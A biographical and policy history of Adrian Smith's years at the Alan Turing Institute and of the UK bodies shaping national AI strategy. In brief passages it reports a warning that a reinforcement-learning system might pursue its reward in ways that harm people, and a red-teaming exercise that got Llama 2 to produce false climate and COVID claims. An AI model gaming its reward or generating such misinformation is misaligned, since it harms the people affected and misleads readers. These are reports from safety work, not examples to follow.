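# Sir Adrian Smith and the Alan Turing Institute's part in UK national AI policy

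## Adrian Smith, the Turing Institute and the bodies that made UK AI policy

Sir Adrian Smith (born 1946) is a British statistician who ran the Alan Turing Institute, the United Kingdom's national institute for data science and artificial intelligence (AI), from September 2018 until July 2023. In those years the government was developing its first national policy on AI, with help from the Institute. Smith sat on the committee of outside experts that advised on the National AI Strategy. Institute researchers wrote guidance on AI ethics and safety for public servants. The Institute also led the AI Standards Hub, a project on technical standards, which are agreed, usually voluntary documents that set out good practice.

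Smith's job title makes his personal contribution to this seem clearer than it is. Other people did most of the writing, and the committee he sat on published its discussions without names.

### A statistician with a government career

Smith took his doctorate at University College London under Dennis Lindley, a leading advocate of Bayesian statistics. A Bayesian starts with a probability distribution p(θ) for an unknown quantity θ and revises it in the light of data y:

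p(θ | y) = p(y | θ) p(θ) / ∫ p(y | θ) p(θ) dθ

With many unknowns, the integral in the rule's denominator is usually intractable. In 1990 Smith and Alan Gelfand published a paper that drew statisticians' attention to a way round it, the Gibbs sampler. A computer draws a random value for one unknown, given the current values of all the others, then does the same for the next and keeps cycling. After enough rounds the draws behave like a sample from p(θ | y), without anyone having to calculate the integral. Three years later Smith, Neil Gordon and David Salmond described the particle filter, which, like the Gibbs sampler, became a standard tool. It tracks a changing quantity by carrying forward a set of guesses and reweighting them as each measurement arrives.

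Smith spent the other half of his career in administration, much of it close to ministers. He was Principal of Queen Mary, University of London, from 1998 to 2008. He then spent four years as a senior civil servant, as director-general for science and research in the department that also covered universities, before becoming vice-chancellor of the University of London. The Royal Statistical Society's *Former RSS president appointed director of Alan Turing Institute* also lists his time as deputy chair of the UK Statistics Authority and his 2017 review of post-16 mathematics for the Treasury and the Department for Education. When the Turing Institute hired him in 2018, its chair, Howard Covington, praised his experience of "working with and within government", as the Institute of Mathematical Statistics reported.

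He took up the post in September 2018, according to *Sir Adrian Smith*, the UK government's official biography. While still in that post, he became President of the Royal Society (2020), the UK's national academy of science, on 30 November 2020 and held that office until 1 December 2025.

Smith probably left the Institute in July 2023. He had been due to stand down that September, according to Research Professional News' *Royal Society president Adrian Smith approaching end of five-year term*. The Alan Turing Institute's *Annual Report 2023–24* (2024) records that the trustees appointed Jean Innes as chief executive in June 2023 and that Smith had stood down "earlier in 2023", which could mean he left before June. However, the minutes of the AI Council (2023), the advisory committee he belonged to, still list him under the Institute on 21 June. The same minutes mark other members as "formerly"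 of Mastercard or Ocado, so the affiliations were apparently up to date. Innes started in July, according to her Alan Turing Institute biography, and Smith probably handed over to her then. If so, he ran the Institute while president of the Royal Society for about two years and eight months.

### What the Institute was

The idea came from the Council for Science and Technology, which advises the Prime Minister. In 2013 it urged the government to create a national centre for algorithms and data science. George Osborne, then Chancellor, announced the Institute in his 2014 Budget, with £42 million for its first five years. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a public funder of university research now part of UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), ran a competition to choose the universities. Cambridge, Edinburgh, Oxford, Warwick and University College London won, and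 each put in £5 million.

These five and EPSRC founded the Institute in March 2015 as a registered charity and a company limited by guarantee, which has members instead of shareholders. The Institute added AI to its remit in 2017 on a government recommendation, according to the Alan Turing Institute's *Annual Report 2022-23* (2023). On 1 April 2018, five months before Smith arrived, eight more universities joined, making thirteen: Birmingham, Bristol, Exeter, Leeds, Manchester, Newcastle, Southampton and Queen Mary. The newcomers had five-year partnership agreements, which expired in March 2023. The founders kept control. Each of the six appointed one trustee, their trustees always had to form a majority of the board, and the founders had to agree unanimously on a chair. The trustees set the Institute's aims and approved its budget, while Smith led the executive team that ran it from day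 to day.

EPSRC was both a member of the charity and its main source of money. In 2021–22, research councils supplied £35 million of the Institute's £51.1 million income. The following year EPSRC alone supplied £28.7 million out of £52.5 million, or about 55%, and £10 million of EPSRC's contribution covered core running costs. Grants to the founding and partner universities made up 40% of the Institute's spending in 2021–22.

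The arrangement was also short-term. After the first five-year award ended, EPSRC topped up the core budget with awards of £10 million, and the Institute got no second long settlement until 2024. Its leaders later admitted in the Institute's 2023–24 report that its work had been "constrained by short-term core funding". EPSRC could also demand changes to the charity's governance. Its five-yearly review, the *Alan Turing Institute QQR Final Report* (2024), came with funding conditions, the most important of which was governance reform. The members rewrote the constitution in February 2024. Smith had left by then, but throughout his time the Institute had depended on EPSRC for funding, which gave EPSRC this leverage.

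None of this gave the Institute any authority over policy. Its charitable object is "the furtherance of education for the public benefit", chiefly through research, knowledge exchange and public engagement. It could not make a rule, inspect a company or commit a department to spending. It could publish advice, but its influence depended on whether officials asked for the work and used it.

### Who did what, 2017 to 2023

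The division of labour in UK AI policy goes back to a review that the computer scientist Dame Wendy Hall and the AI executive Jérôme Pesenti wrote for the government in October 2017. Four of the eighteen proposals in *Recommendations of the review* (2017) named the Institute. Hall and Pesenti wanted it to become the national institute for AI as well as data science, "no longer limited to five universities". They proposed a fellowship programme in its name and wanted it to help coordinate the computing capacity that AI researchers needed. They also wanted it to work with the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, on a framework for explaining decisions that AI systems make. Separately, they recommended creating a UK AI Council.

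Ministers accepted most of this in April 2018 in the *AI Sector Deal*, a joint package with industry and universities worth up to £950 million, about a third of it from existing budgets. The Deal listed £42 million of EPSRC funding for the Institute, the same figure as in the 2014 Budget, so this was probably not new money. It also set up three bodies.

The Office for Artificial Intelligence (Office for AI) was a team of civil servants, which ITPro's *Expert appointments boost government's AI Council* described as a joint unit of the business and digital departments. According to the 2019 one-year progress report on the UK government's *AI Sector Deal*, the Office was responsible for delivering the Deal's commitments and overseeing the wider government programme on AI and data. The Deal also tasked it with creating and delivering an AI strategy with the AI Council. Of the bodies described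 here, it was the one inside government responsible for AI policy, and it answered to ministers.

The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) had a narrower brief. After a public consultation, the UK government explained that ministers wanted a permanent means of identifying where AI and data needed clearer guidelines or regulation. *Championing responsible innovation* (2023), written by CDEI staff, describes how the Centre was by then also producing guidance, governance frameworks and tools for other organisations. Some of this work covered AI assurance, meaning audits, tests, certification and similar checks that let outsiders judge whether a system can be trusted. The Institute's own ethics researchers worked on much the same subjects.

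The third body was the AI Council, and here Smith had a seat.

### The AI Council, from 2019 to 2023

The government named the AI Council's members on 16 May 2019. The UK government's *Leading experts appointed to AI Council* lists 21 people besides the chair, the technology entrepreneur Tabitha Goldstaub. They included Smith, Hall, the DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman, senior figures from Mastercard and Ocado, and the head of Microsoft's Cambridge research laboratory. Membership had fallen to 19, including the chair and Smith, by the time the Council closed, according to the UK government's *AI Council*.

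The Sector Deal had promised a committee that would "drive action" and "oversee implementation of the deal", but the UK government's *AI Council Terms of Reference* set up the Council as a weaker, non-statutory advisory body. Members were unpaid, met quarterly and gave about two days a quarter. The Office for AI supplied the secretariat, took the minutes and advised on the Council's annual priorities. Departments had to respond to any recommendation at the next meeting but did not have to accept it.

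Under the rules, members sat "in a personal and voluntary capacity", so Smith did not represent the Institute, even though government lists printed its name beside his. The rules also meant that the published summaries did not attribute discussion to anyone, unless somebody had a conflict of interest to declare. The public record does not show what Smith argued for in those meetings, if he argued for anything in particular.

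The Council met for the last time on 21 June 2023. Smith sent apologies. Blake Bower, a director in the new Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, told members that the department wanted a more flexible arrangement, consulting individual experts as questions came up. Ministers announced the change on 7 July. They explained in the UK government's *AI Council* (2023) that members' terms were ending and that a wider group of advisers would take over, alongside a new Foundation Model Taskforce for AI safety and research. In October, Paul Scully, a minister, repeated this in a written answer, available in Parallel Parliament's *AI Council and Frontier AI Taskforce* (2023).

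Expiring terms explain why individual members left, but not why the Council closed, because ministers could have invited new people. A term lasted up to three years and members could expect to serve two at most, so those who joined in May 2019 were already past their first. The more likely reasons for the closure are the one Bower gave and the government's turn towards the Taskforce in 2023. Hall, who had proposed the Council, told a committee of the UK Parliament that she no longer had an official role or received updates, and could not say "whether there is a functioning AI strategy". She added that ministers had "quietly let go" the CDEI's advisory board in August. The Office for AI was still in place.

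### What can be credited to Smith

It is easy to give Smith too much credit for the Public Policy Programme, the team that did much of the Institute's work for government. The Alan Turing Institute dates the programme to May 2018, four months before he arrived. His predecessor, Sir Alan Wilson, was still "shortly to step down" on 3 September 2018, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute (2018), the data and AI research body that Wilson was about to chair. Smith was in charge when the programme published its ethics and safety guide for the public sector in 2019, but David Leslie, a researcher at the Turing Institute, wrote it.

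Smith may well have protected the team's budget or helped it gain access in Whitehall. Directors often do such things, which leave little public record. It is safer to credit him personally with what he wrote, said or signed, and to treat the rest as the Institute's work during his directorship.

A further complication is that from November 2020 Smith could be speaking for either the Institute or the Royal Society. When he wrote about AI risk after the government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, he was writing as President of the Royal Society and had left the Institute about four months earlier.

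The main events in the Institute's policy work, and in what came after it, were these:

- **2019:** The Institute publishes "Understanding Artificial Intelligence Ethics and Safety", its guide for the public sector.
- **2020:** The Institute and the Information Commissioner's Office publish guidance on explaining AI decisions, as Hall and Pesenti had proposed.
- **January 2021:** The AI Council publishes its AI Roadmap, with 16 recommendations for a national strategy.
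- **September 2021:** The government publishes the National AI Strategy, a ten-year plan.
- **2022:** The Institute, the British Standards Institution and the National Physical Laboratory launch the AI Standards Hub.
- **November 2023:** Smith attends the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park.
- **July 2025:** Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, tells the Institute to concentrate on defence and national security.

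## Advising on the national strategy: the 2021 AI Roadmap and what followed

The AI Council published its *AI Roadmap* in January 2021, a little over two years after Smith took over the Institute. Smith was a member of the Council, which called on the government to write a national AI strategy and made 16 recommendations, on subjects from school teaching to defence. The Council wanted investment to rise for a decade or more and pointed to spending abroad. Germany had committed €3.1 billion up to 2025 and France €1.5 billion up to 2022, while the United States had announced $1 billion over five years for 12 new research institutes. In most areas the Council thought the UK should "double down" on what it already had, including the Institute.

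### What the Council wanted for the Institute

In its second recommendation, the Council asked the government to make the Institute "truly national" by investing in centres around the country, and to give it "assured long term public sector funding", but did not name a sum.

None of the Institute's thirteen universities was in Wales or Northern Ireland, and only Edinburgh was in Scotland. The Council wrote that UK research could not reach its full potential while the membership model was "inadvertently excluding excellent research teams across the four nations". It suggested making the Institute the headquarters of a network of physical and virtual centres. The centres would do research, help local businesses develop and use AI, and train people at every level from apprentices to researchers. One possible model was the government's National Cyber Security Centre.

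The argument for long-term funding was that nobody can plan a research programme on short awards. The Council argued that secure funding would allow the Institute to give "visible national leadership on matters of AI security and ethics", work with foreign partners, and pursue problems such as explainable AI, meaning systems whose decisions people can understand.

The Council's evidence for the Institute's success was fairly thin. It credited the Institute with helping to create a new discipline, data-centric engineering, and with advising departments across government. But the figures it gave were mostly counts of activity, such as 77 new fellows in a year (making 369 in all) and 116 events. These reflect the Institute's growth but don't measure the quality of its research or whether anyone used it.

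### The meetings and the survey

Ministers took up the call for a strategy within two months. On 11 March 2021 Oliver Dowden, the digital secretary, told the Council that his department had announced one that day, according to the AI Council's *Minutes* (2021). At the same meeting, for which Smith had sent apologies, officials from the Office for AI outlined the scope of the strategy and asked members what they wanted from it.

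He attended the next discussion, on 18 May, when officials presented the strategy's emerging themes, and another on 9 September, thirteen days before publication. The AI Council's *Minutes of the Previous Meeting* (2021) show that by then officials had settled on three main aims, each with short-, medium- and long-term actions. Members discussed the timing, the overall narrative, how the strategy would fit with the Spending Review (the Treasury's process for setting departmental budgets) and the Council's part in delivery.

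Smith attended two of the three meetings, which gave him the chance to comment on the strategy at two useful moments, but the minutes, as usual, attribute no remarks to him. None of the three sets of minutes records a declaration of interest by any member, although no agenda item dealt specifically with the Institute's funding.

The AI Council's *Minutes* (2021) for its May meeting record that the Institute agreed to help host and analyse an online survey of people working in and around AI. More than 400 people responded. The UK government's *National AI Strategy* (2021) included two of the findings: 81% of respondents saw significant barriers to recruiting and retaining top AI talent in their field in the UK, and only 18% thought the existing workforce had access to enough training in AI skills.

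The main worry with these numbers is that the Council publicised the survey and people probably chose whether to answer, so those with a complaint about hiring may have been more likely to take part. Sampling error for a random sample of 400 would be about four percentage points either way, too little to change the conclusion. Other evidence in the Strategy supports that conclusion, however. In separate research by Ipsos MORI for the Office for AI, half of the firms surveyed reported that a shortage of suitable candidates had affected their business plans.

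The government agreed that there was a skills problem but was cautious about paying to fix it. The Council's Roadmap reported enough unmet demand to justify five to ten times as many graduate-level places as the 2017 review had proposed, but the Strategy promised to "continue supporting existing interventions" at master's and doctoral level. It also offered new visa routes for skilled workers, which the government had already announced in a separate innovation strategy.

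### From headquarters to hub

The government published the Strategy on 22 September 2021. It credited the Council with "a central role in gathering evidence" and called the Roadmap "a valuable set of recommendations".

The Institute's new role was part of a larger plan. UKRI was to launch a National AI Research and Innovation Programme across all its research councils, because the government considered the existing landscape "rich but siloed and discipline-focused". The programme would support several "nationally distributed AI ecosystems" in which researchers and businesses could work together, forming a national effort "with the Alan Turing Institute as its hub". The Institute would convene and coordinate the programme, and businesses and departments would go through the Institute to find expertise.

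This is recognisably the Council's idea, except that the programme belonged to UKRI, so the Institute would be coordinating work that another body had launched and would pay for. The government also put the programme in the slowest of its three timetables, "next 12 months and beyond". It promised the Institute no money in the passage on the hub or in the Strategy's list of key actions, possibly because the Spending Review was still a month away.

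| | Asked for (Roadmap, January 2021) | Promised (Strategy, September 2021) | Delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Money** | "Assured long term public sector funding", no sum named | No sum attached to the hub role | Core awards of £10 million, then £100 million over five years from the March 2024 Budget |
| **Regional role** | Headquarters of a network of regional centres | "Hub" of a UKRI research programme | Plan for an open university network, March 2023 |
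| **Membership** | Change to a model that shut out good research teams | No change mentioned alongside the hub role | Eight partnership agreements expired in March 2023; members rewrote the constitution in February 2024 |

The long settlement came more than three years after the Roadmap, and probably about eight months after Smith left. It averaged £20 million a year, twice the earlier core awards, but the government tied it to health, the environment and defence.

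In the Strategy, ministers promised to "renew and strengthen" the Council's role so that it could guide delivery, but they closed the Council less than two years later.

Smith publicly welcomed the Strategy as one of fifteen people quoted in *New ten-year plan to make the UK a global AI superpower*, the UK government's press release for the launch. He called the Strategy "a major moment" and wanted to "capitalise on this momentum" to raise the UK's international standing. He said the Institute was building strength in "responsible, safe, ethical and inclusive AI research", but did not mention the hub role or the missing money. Others were a little more pointed. Jacqueline de Rojas, president of the trade body techUK, told the government that it "must now focus on operationalising the strategy". Smith's statement was a supportive line for a minister's press release, so it is a poor guide to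 what he thought of the Strategy's details.

### The director's seat on the Council

Smith had an apparent conflict of interest, because he sat on the Council when it recommended more secure public funding for the Institute, which he ran. The Roadmap's passage on the Institute does not mention the conflict, although the government had made his membership public in 2019. Whether it mattered depends on what the Council would have recommended without him.

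Smith was probably not the main influence on what the Roadmap said about the Institute. The Council had 21 members in 2021, including the chair, and it drew on more than 100 outside experts for the Roadmap. Hall and Pesenti had already proposed opening the Institute to more universities in 2017, before Smith became its director, and Hall also sat on the Council. Some Council members had reason to be hard on the Institute because their universities did not belong to it. Pete Burnap was at Cardiff, Máire O'Neill at Queen's University Belfast and Nick Jennings at Imperial College London.

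The Council's criticism of the membership model is weaker evidence of independence than it looks, because the remedy would have given the Institute a bigger role and steadier funding, which an ambitious director could happily have endorsed. The survey has a similar but smaller problem. The Institute helped to analyse evidence of a skills shortage while running fellowships and training that more spending on skills might support.

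The recommendation seems to reflect a widely held view that also suited Smith. If he did lobby for it, he had gained little by the time he left, since the Institute still relied on short-term awards.

### Turing 2.0

In March 2023, about four months before Smith's probable departure, the Institute published a five-year plan, *Turing 2.0*. Smith's foreword contains some of his few signed remarks on the Institute's purpose. He saw "untapped potential for the public good" in data science and AI, and thought "a national institute is key to unlocking it". He wanted the Institute to work across disciplines on some of society's "thorniest challenges" and to inform policymakers and the public. In a second foreword, Doug Gurr, who chaired the trustees, named the three challenges the Institute had chosen: health, defence and security, and the environment and sustainability.

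The plan drew heavily on the Strategy. The Institute claimed a "central, UK-wide leadership role" in delivering the Strategy, which it would fulfil by setting research agendas that brought others together, turning ideas into products and services at scale, promoting informed debate, and advising on ethics, standards and regulation.

The plan also dealt with the Council's complaint about membership. The Institute, which already counted 38 universities in its wider community, would set up a new network with "minimal barriers" to entry and invite every UK university that met its eligibility criteria. The network would be looser than the regional centres the Council had suggested, and presumably much cheaper.

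It is debatable how far the plan narrowed the Institute's work. The Institute accepted that it could not solve every problem in the field and wanted to deepen its activities instead of expanding them. But it also proposed to reach small firms, local community networks and AI research hubs, in addition to working with universities, companies, government departments and 23 public research laboratories as it already did. Later reviewers complained that the Institute lacked focus.

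### Smith's later criticism of UKRI

Smith spoke more freely after he left the Institute. On 9 September 2025, near the end of his term as President of the Royal Society, he gave evidence to the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee. Baroness Neville-Jones asked what advice he had for the new leaders of UKRI, and he replied that "UKRI never properly owned AI strategically" (*One-off evidence session with Sir Adrian Smith*, 2025). As an example, he said that as head of the Institute he had "an umbilical cord to one of the research councils, the EPSRC", although AI mattered just as much to medicine and the environment, which other councils fund.

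UKRI has seven research councils, each with its own fields, and an institute that depends on one of them has to satisfy that council first, even when its work is on hospitals or climate. The 2021 Strategy was supposed to fix this with a programme that spanned all the councils and had the Institute at its hub. Smith remained in charge of the Institute for nearly two years after that, and his answer implies that he thought the fix had not worked. However, he told the same committee that in the new leaders' place he would leave UKRI's structure alone.

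Smith also complained of "policy churn and stop-start investment" in science generally. He had held introductory meetings with six science ministers in his five years at the Royal Society. He argued for planning over ten years, much as the AI Council had done for the Institute's funding in 2021.

Smith had an interest in blaming the funder, because he had run the Institute for almost five years and it was in serious trouble by September 2025. But the Institute's later leaders also blamed short-term funding, and the government had itself described UK AI research as siloed. His diagnosis is plausible, though it leaves out what the Institute might have done better with the money it had.

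### The Institute after Smith

An independent panel gave the first outside assessment in April 2024, in its five-yearly review of the Institute. UKRI's *Review to shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute* presented the review as a guide to building on success, and EPSRC was pleased that the panel saw "clear value" in having a national institute. Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute governance ‘not fit for purpose’* (2024) reported that the panel also called the Institute's governance a "hindrance" and wanted a stronger funding settlement. Some of this reflects on Smith's tenure, because the governance structure was still in place when he left, although he had inherited it and could not rewrite it himself.

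The staff disputes came under Smith's successor, Jean Innes. In early 2024, about 180 staff signed a letter of concern about diversity after the Institute appointed four men to senior posts to carry out Turing 2.0. That October, the Institute began a redundancy consultation that affected around 140 of its 440 staff. In December, 93 employees told the board they had no confidence in the executive leadership. Smith had signed the foreword to Turing 2.0, the plan in dispute, but he had no part in the appointments or the cuts.

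In July 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, demanded that the Institute focus on defence and national security and change its leadership, and he warned that the government could review the Institute's long-term funding in 2026. Defence was already one of the three challenges in Turing 2.0, but Kyle wanted it to come first. The Institute's leaders agreed to do more defence work. Times Higher Education's *Turing to 'step up' defence work after government pressure* reported that they also promised to continue work on health and the environment where it served the government's missions or the interests of private and philanthropic funders.

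Innes announced her resignation on 4 September 2025, five days before Smith's appearance in the Lords. In February 2026 the Institute named George Williamson as its next chief executive, to start in May. He came from His Majesty's Government Communications Centre, which develops technology for the security services. Gurr resigned as chair on 1 April 2026.

A day later, UKTN's *Alan Turing Institute deemed ‘unsatisfactory’ in review* (2026) reported on another review, by UKRI. The review found "clear evidence of scientific excellence", but judged that "overall strategic alignment and value for money are not yet satisfactory". Its main recommendation was a single mission with "national resilience, security and defence at its core", according to Research Live's *Value for money at the Alan Turing Institute ‘not yet satisfactory'*. The reviewers also wanted stronger governance, the return of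 outside scientific scrutiny and an agreed way to measure value for money. UKRI promised to help the new chief executive produce a plan by September 2026 and then to have it independently assessed.

UKRI's *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute* describes the exercise as independent, but UKRI commissioned it, and its subject was the Institute's performance. It was therefore unlikely to test Smith's complaint that UKRI had never had a proper strategy for AI. The Institute may have spread itself too thin partly because no one above it had decided what it should do, in which case both criticisms would be right.

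On 30 November 2026 Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on ‘value for money’* (2026) reported that a midterm review had found "positive progress". The review may have been the follow-up assessment that UKRI had promised. The move to a single mission looked incomplete that autumn. In October the Institute advertised for a senior scientist in "sovereign language modelling", work on language models as a matter of national importance. The advertisement, in The Alan Turing Institute's *Vacancy Search Results*, still listed the environment and sustainability among the Institute's mission areas, along with defence, national security and fundamental AI research, but it did not list health, one of the three challenges in the plan that Smith introduced.

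## Writing ethics and safety guidance for public servants, and Smith's view of AI risk

The Institute's most direct contribution to government AI policy under Smith was probably a guide for public servants, because one of its researchers wrote it and the government issued it. Between November 2018 and April 2019, the Office for AI and the Government Digital Service, which helps departments build online services, reviewed how the public sector could use AI. They found that project teams needed more specific advice, and in June 2019 they published *A guide to using artificial intelligence in the public sector*.

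The two government bodies led the work and the Institute contributed the guidance on ethics and safety, according to the University of Southampton's *Using AI in the public sector* (2019). David Leslie wrote the guidance as a separate document, *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety* (2019). The UK government summarised it in a chapter of its own guide and told readers to consult the full text before acting on the advice.

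### How the guide works

Leslie gave project teams a set of values for deciding whether to go ahead, four principles to follow while building and using the system, and a method of keeping records throughout. The effort should be in proportion to the risks, since a spam filter raises fewer problems than a system that tests blood samples for cancer.

The values are respect, connect, care and protect, which Leslie drew from medical ethics and human rights. They cover people's freedom to run their own lives, their relationships with each other, their wellbeing, and fair treatment and the public interest. A team applies them by filling in a Stakeholder Impact Assessment. The team identifies the people the system could affect and the most vulnerable among them, and considers whether what the model predicts is a fair stand-in for the project's real aim. If the likely effects are significant, the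 team should invite public comment. It should revisit the assessment before launch, publish it, and consult the public again once the system is running. The form has open questions and no score or pass mark, so the team has to judge whether the answers are good enough.

The principles are fairness, accountability, sustainability and transparency. Leslie called the minimum standard of fairness "discriminatory non-harm". To meet it, a team should use representative data, leave out features it cannot justify, check that results do not discriminate, and train staff to use the system without bias. Accountability means that a person is answerable for every stage and that outsiders can audit the work. Sustainability covers the system's long-term effects on people as well as its technical safety. To be transparent, a team should be able to explain a result in everyday language and justify how it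 built the system.

The guidance is especially firm about models that nobody can interpret. Leslie wanted teams to use simpler techniques, such as decision trees, where these would work. He advised them to choose another model if theirs used social or demographic data and was too complex for anyone to check its inferences for discrimination. According to the Alan Turing Institute, he later co-wrote, with the Information Commissioner's Office, the 2020 guidance on explaining AI decisions.

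The record-keeping method is the "process-based governance framework". The team maps out who is responsible for each check, at what stage, and when somebody must follow it up. It then keeps a digital log of what happened, including a factsheet on where the data came from and how it prepared them. An auditor can use the log to reconstruct decisions, and the team can show different parts of it to different readers when some information must stay confidential.

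### What Leslie meant by safety

Leslie defined a safe system as accurate, reliable, secure and robust, meaning that it gives correct outputs often enough for its purpose, behaves as its designers intended, resists attack and keeps working in difficult conditions. The hazards he described are mostly practical. A model can go out of date as the population changes, or fail on cases unlike those in its training data. An attacker can alter an input to cause an error, or tamper with the training data.

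One hazard Leslie described is closer to later arguments about extreme risk. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to maximise a reward that its designers have defined. Leslie warned that it might earn the reward in a way that harms people. AI safety researchers call this problem misalignment, but Leslie treated it as a fault in a particular system that a project team could guard against. He suggested simulations, continuous monitoring, better interpretability, and a way for humans to override the system or shut it down.

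### An illustrative case: flagging households in need

In this invented example, a council wants a model to flag households likely to need help, so that staff can visit and offer support. The council has good records on its own tenants but limited records on private renters. In a trial, staff visit 1,000 households from each group, whether or not the model flagged them, so the council can see where the model was wrong.

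| | Council tenants | Private renters | Private renters, lower cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Households in need** | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| **Households flagged** | 200 | 75 | 125 |
| **Flagged and in need** | 160 | 60 | 80 |
| **Share of those in need that the model flags** | 80% | 60% | 80% |
| **Share of those not in need that it flags** | 5% | 1.7% | 5% |
| **Share of flags that are correct** | 80% | 80% | 64% |

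At the original cut-off, 80% of flagged households in each group need help, so a flag is equally trustworthy in both. But the model misses 20% of the tenants in need and 40% of the private renters in need. It therefore meets one of the six definitions of a fair outcome that Leslie listed (equal precision) but fails another (equal true positive rates).

The council could lower the cut-off for private renters, as in the last column. Both error rates would then match those for tenants, but staff would make 50 more visits to find 20 more households, and flags on private renters would be less trustworthy. The conflict comes from the difference in need between the groups. If p is the share of a group in need, t the share of those households that the model flags and f the share of the others that it flags, then the share of flags that are correct is:

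tp / (tp + f(1 − p))

Suppose a model catches the same share of true cases in two groups and wrongly flags the same share of everyone else. A smaller share of its flags will then be correct in the group where true cases are rarer, unless it raises no false alarms. Leslie told teams to expect "unavoidable trade-offs" of this kind.

A team following the guide would have started work well before the trial. In its impact assessment, it would have considered what the model was predicting. If the training data were past referrals to social services, the model might be predicting who comes to the council's attention rather than who is in need. The team would also have recorded in the factsheet that it had little data on private renters. After the trial, the team should try to correct the gap and choose a definition of fairness, with technical and policy staff deciding together. It should then publish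 a Fairness Position Statement that explains the choice in plain language. The council should also train its visiting staff neither to defer to the flags nor to ignore them.

Leslie left the choice of definition to the team. When a flag leads to an offer of help, missing a household in need is arguably worse than making a wasted visit, which favours the lower cut-off. If a flag could lead to an investigation of the parents, the council might reasonably choose the higher one. A separate cut-off for private renters is also hard to reconcile with Leslie's demand that teams apply any rule to everyone in the same way. A council could follow the guide carefully and defend either choice, but residents could at least read its reasons and object.

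### The update, and who used the guidance

In June 2019 Leslie promised that a workbook of case studies and exercises would follow "shortly", but it took more than four years. In the Strategy of September 2021, the UK government listed an update of the guide, including interactive workbooks, among its actions. The Office for AI and EPSRC helped to fund the work, which ran from 2021 to 2023, according to the Alan Turing Institute's *AI Fairness in Practice* (2024), one of the eight resulting workbooks. UKAuthority's *Turing Institute produces public sector tools for ethical AI* reported that the Institute had published the first four by December 2023 and was planning a digital platform for training. Much of the work therefore took place under Smith, but he had left before the workbooks appeared.

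When the workbooks came out, Leslie said that public servants now widely used the 2019 guide. He was its author, however, and a count of the projects that had followed it would be better evidence. Firmer evidence comes from February 2024, when the Institute produced *Process Based Governance in Action*, a version of the governance framework for the Department for Business and Trade. The guide also appears in the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*. So people knew about the guide and at least one department wanted its own version, but this does not show whether any public service became fairer or safer as a result.

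Most of the guidance was voluntary. In their foreword to the government's guide, three ministers wrote only that they "encourage" public servants to follow it. Leslie pointed out that fairness, accountability and transparency are legal duties where a system processes personal data, but those duties come from data protection law, not the guide.

Public servants also had too many sets of principles to choose from. In February 2020 the Committee on Standards in Public Life, which advises the Prime Minister on ethical standards, counted three: Leslie's, the OECD's and the government's own Data Ethics Framework. The Committee said it was "unclear how these work together", a passage the UK government reprinted in its *Government Response to the Committee on Standards in Public Life's 2020 Report*. In the original report, the Committee also called the governance of public-sector AI "a work in progress".

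By 2026 the government's main guidance came from its own officials. The Government Digital Service published an AI Playbook in February 2025 and a new Data and AI Ethics Framework in January 2026, and recruited an outside panel to advise on responsible use. Leslie had written his guide to supplement the old Data Ethics Framework. The new one covers AI directly, which may partly address the Committee's complaint about competing principles. The Institute's workbooks are still available for more detail, but a public servant looking for official advice would now probably start with the Playbook or the new framework.

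### Whether regulators could cope

The Institute's ethics researchers also advised on regulation. Ministers had so far left AI to existing regulators, such as those for financial services and medicines, an approach that works only if those regulators understand the technology. The Office for AI commissioned the Institute to study the problem. *Common regulatory capacity for AI* (Aitken, Leslie and colleagues, 2022) examined how ready regulators were to oversee AI and whether they saw a need to share knowledge and pool resources.

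Most regulators were badly unprepared, according to a summary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin. The researchers were interested in two kinds of readiness, because regulators had to police other people's AI and could also use AI to do their own jobs better.

The government later announced £10 million to help regulators build expertise and tools. The AI Standards Hub credits the 2022 study with informing the government's approach, although the Institute, which leads the Hub, has an interest in making that claim. The Hub also warned that regulators would need more than the £10 million.

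### Who was responsible for long-term risk

Neither the guide nor the study of regulators made the Institute responsible for the most extreme risks. In the Strategy, the UK government said it took seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence", a system with broad, human-like abilities whose goals conflict with ours. It gave the Office for AI the job of coordinating an assessment across government, including of officials' technical expertise. It also promised to work with "national security, defence, and leading researchers" to prevent catastrophes. Institute staff may have been among those researchers, but the Strategy's list of actions on governance names the Institute only for updating the public-sector guide.

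The split followed an older division in British debate. According to *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a study from the Centre for the Governance of AI, worries about catastrophic risk began around 2012, but discussion of regulation at that time centred on bias and discrimination. Leslie's team worked mainly on bias and discrimination. When ministers gave more attention to the most advanced models in 2023, they created the Foundation Model Taskforce and then the AI Safety Institute, which they renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025. That institute is a government body and has never been part of the Alan Turing Institute, despite the similar name.

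### Smith on existential risk

Smith explained his view of AI risk most clearly in an article for the Royal Society after the Bletchley Park summit of November 2023. He acknowledged that senior people in the field, including some of the Society's Fellows, had warned that AI might threaten humanity's survival. But he wanted to "separate reality from the hype", which he thought could distract people from privacy, bias in decision-making tools, misinformation and the effects of AI on work.

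His best evidence concerned misinformation. Shortly before the summit, the Royal Society had held a red-teaming exercise, in which people try to make a system misbehave, with postgraduate students. Within a few hours, the students had used Llama 2, Meta's openly released model, to produce false scientific claims about climate change and COVID-19. The exercise showed that such misuse was easy, but did not measure how often it happened or how many people it misled.

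Others at the summit shared his priorities. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Post-Summit civil society communique* (2023), campaign groups and researchers urged governments to regulate well-established harms instead of "narrowly focusing" on the most advanced models.

People who wanted early action on extreme risks had a strong argument about timing. A council that finds a biased model can fix it and compensate the people it has hurt, but there may be no second chance after people lose control of a far more capable system. The tests, institutions and international agreements therefore have to be in place beforehand, and they take years to build. If so, uncertainty about the danger is a poor reason to wait. The UK government announced that governments and companies at the summit had agreed a plan to test advanced models before and after release, and that countries had chosen the computer scientist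 Yoshua Bengio to lead a report on the state of the science. In a January 2026 speech that appears in Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI*, a member of the House of Lords argued for starting talks on an international agreement even in unpromising times, because no country gains by losing control of its infrastructure or weapons.

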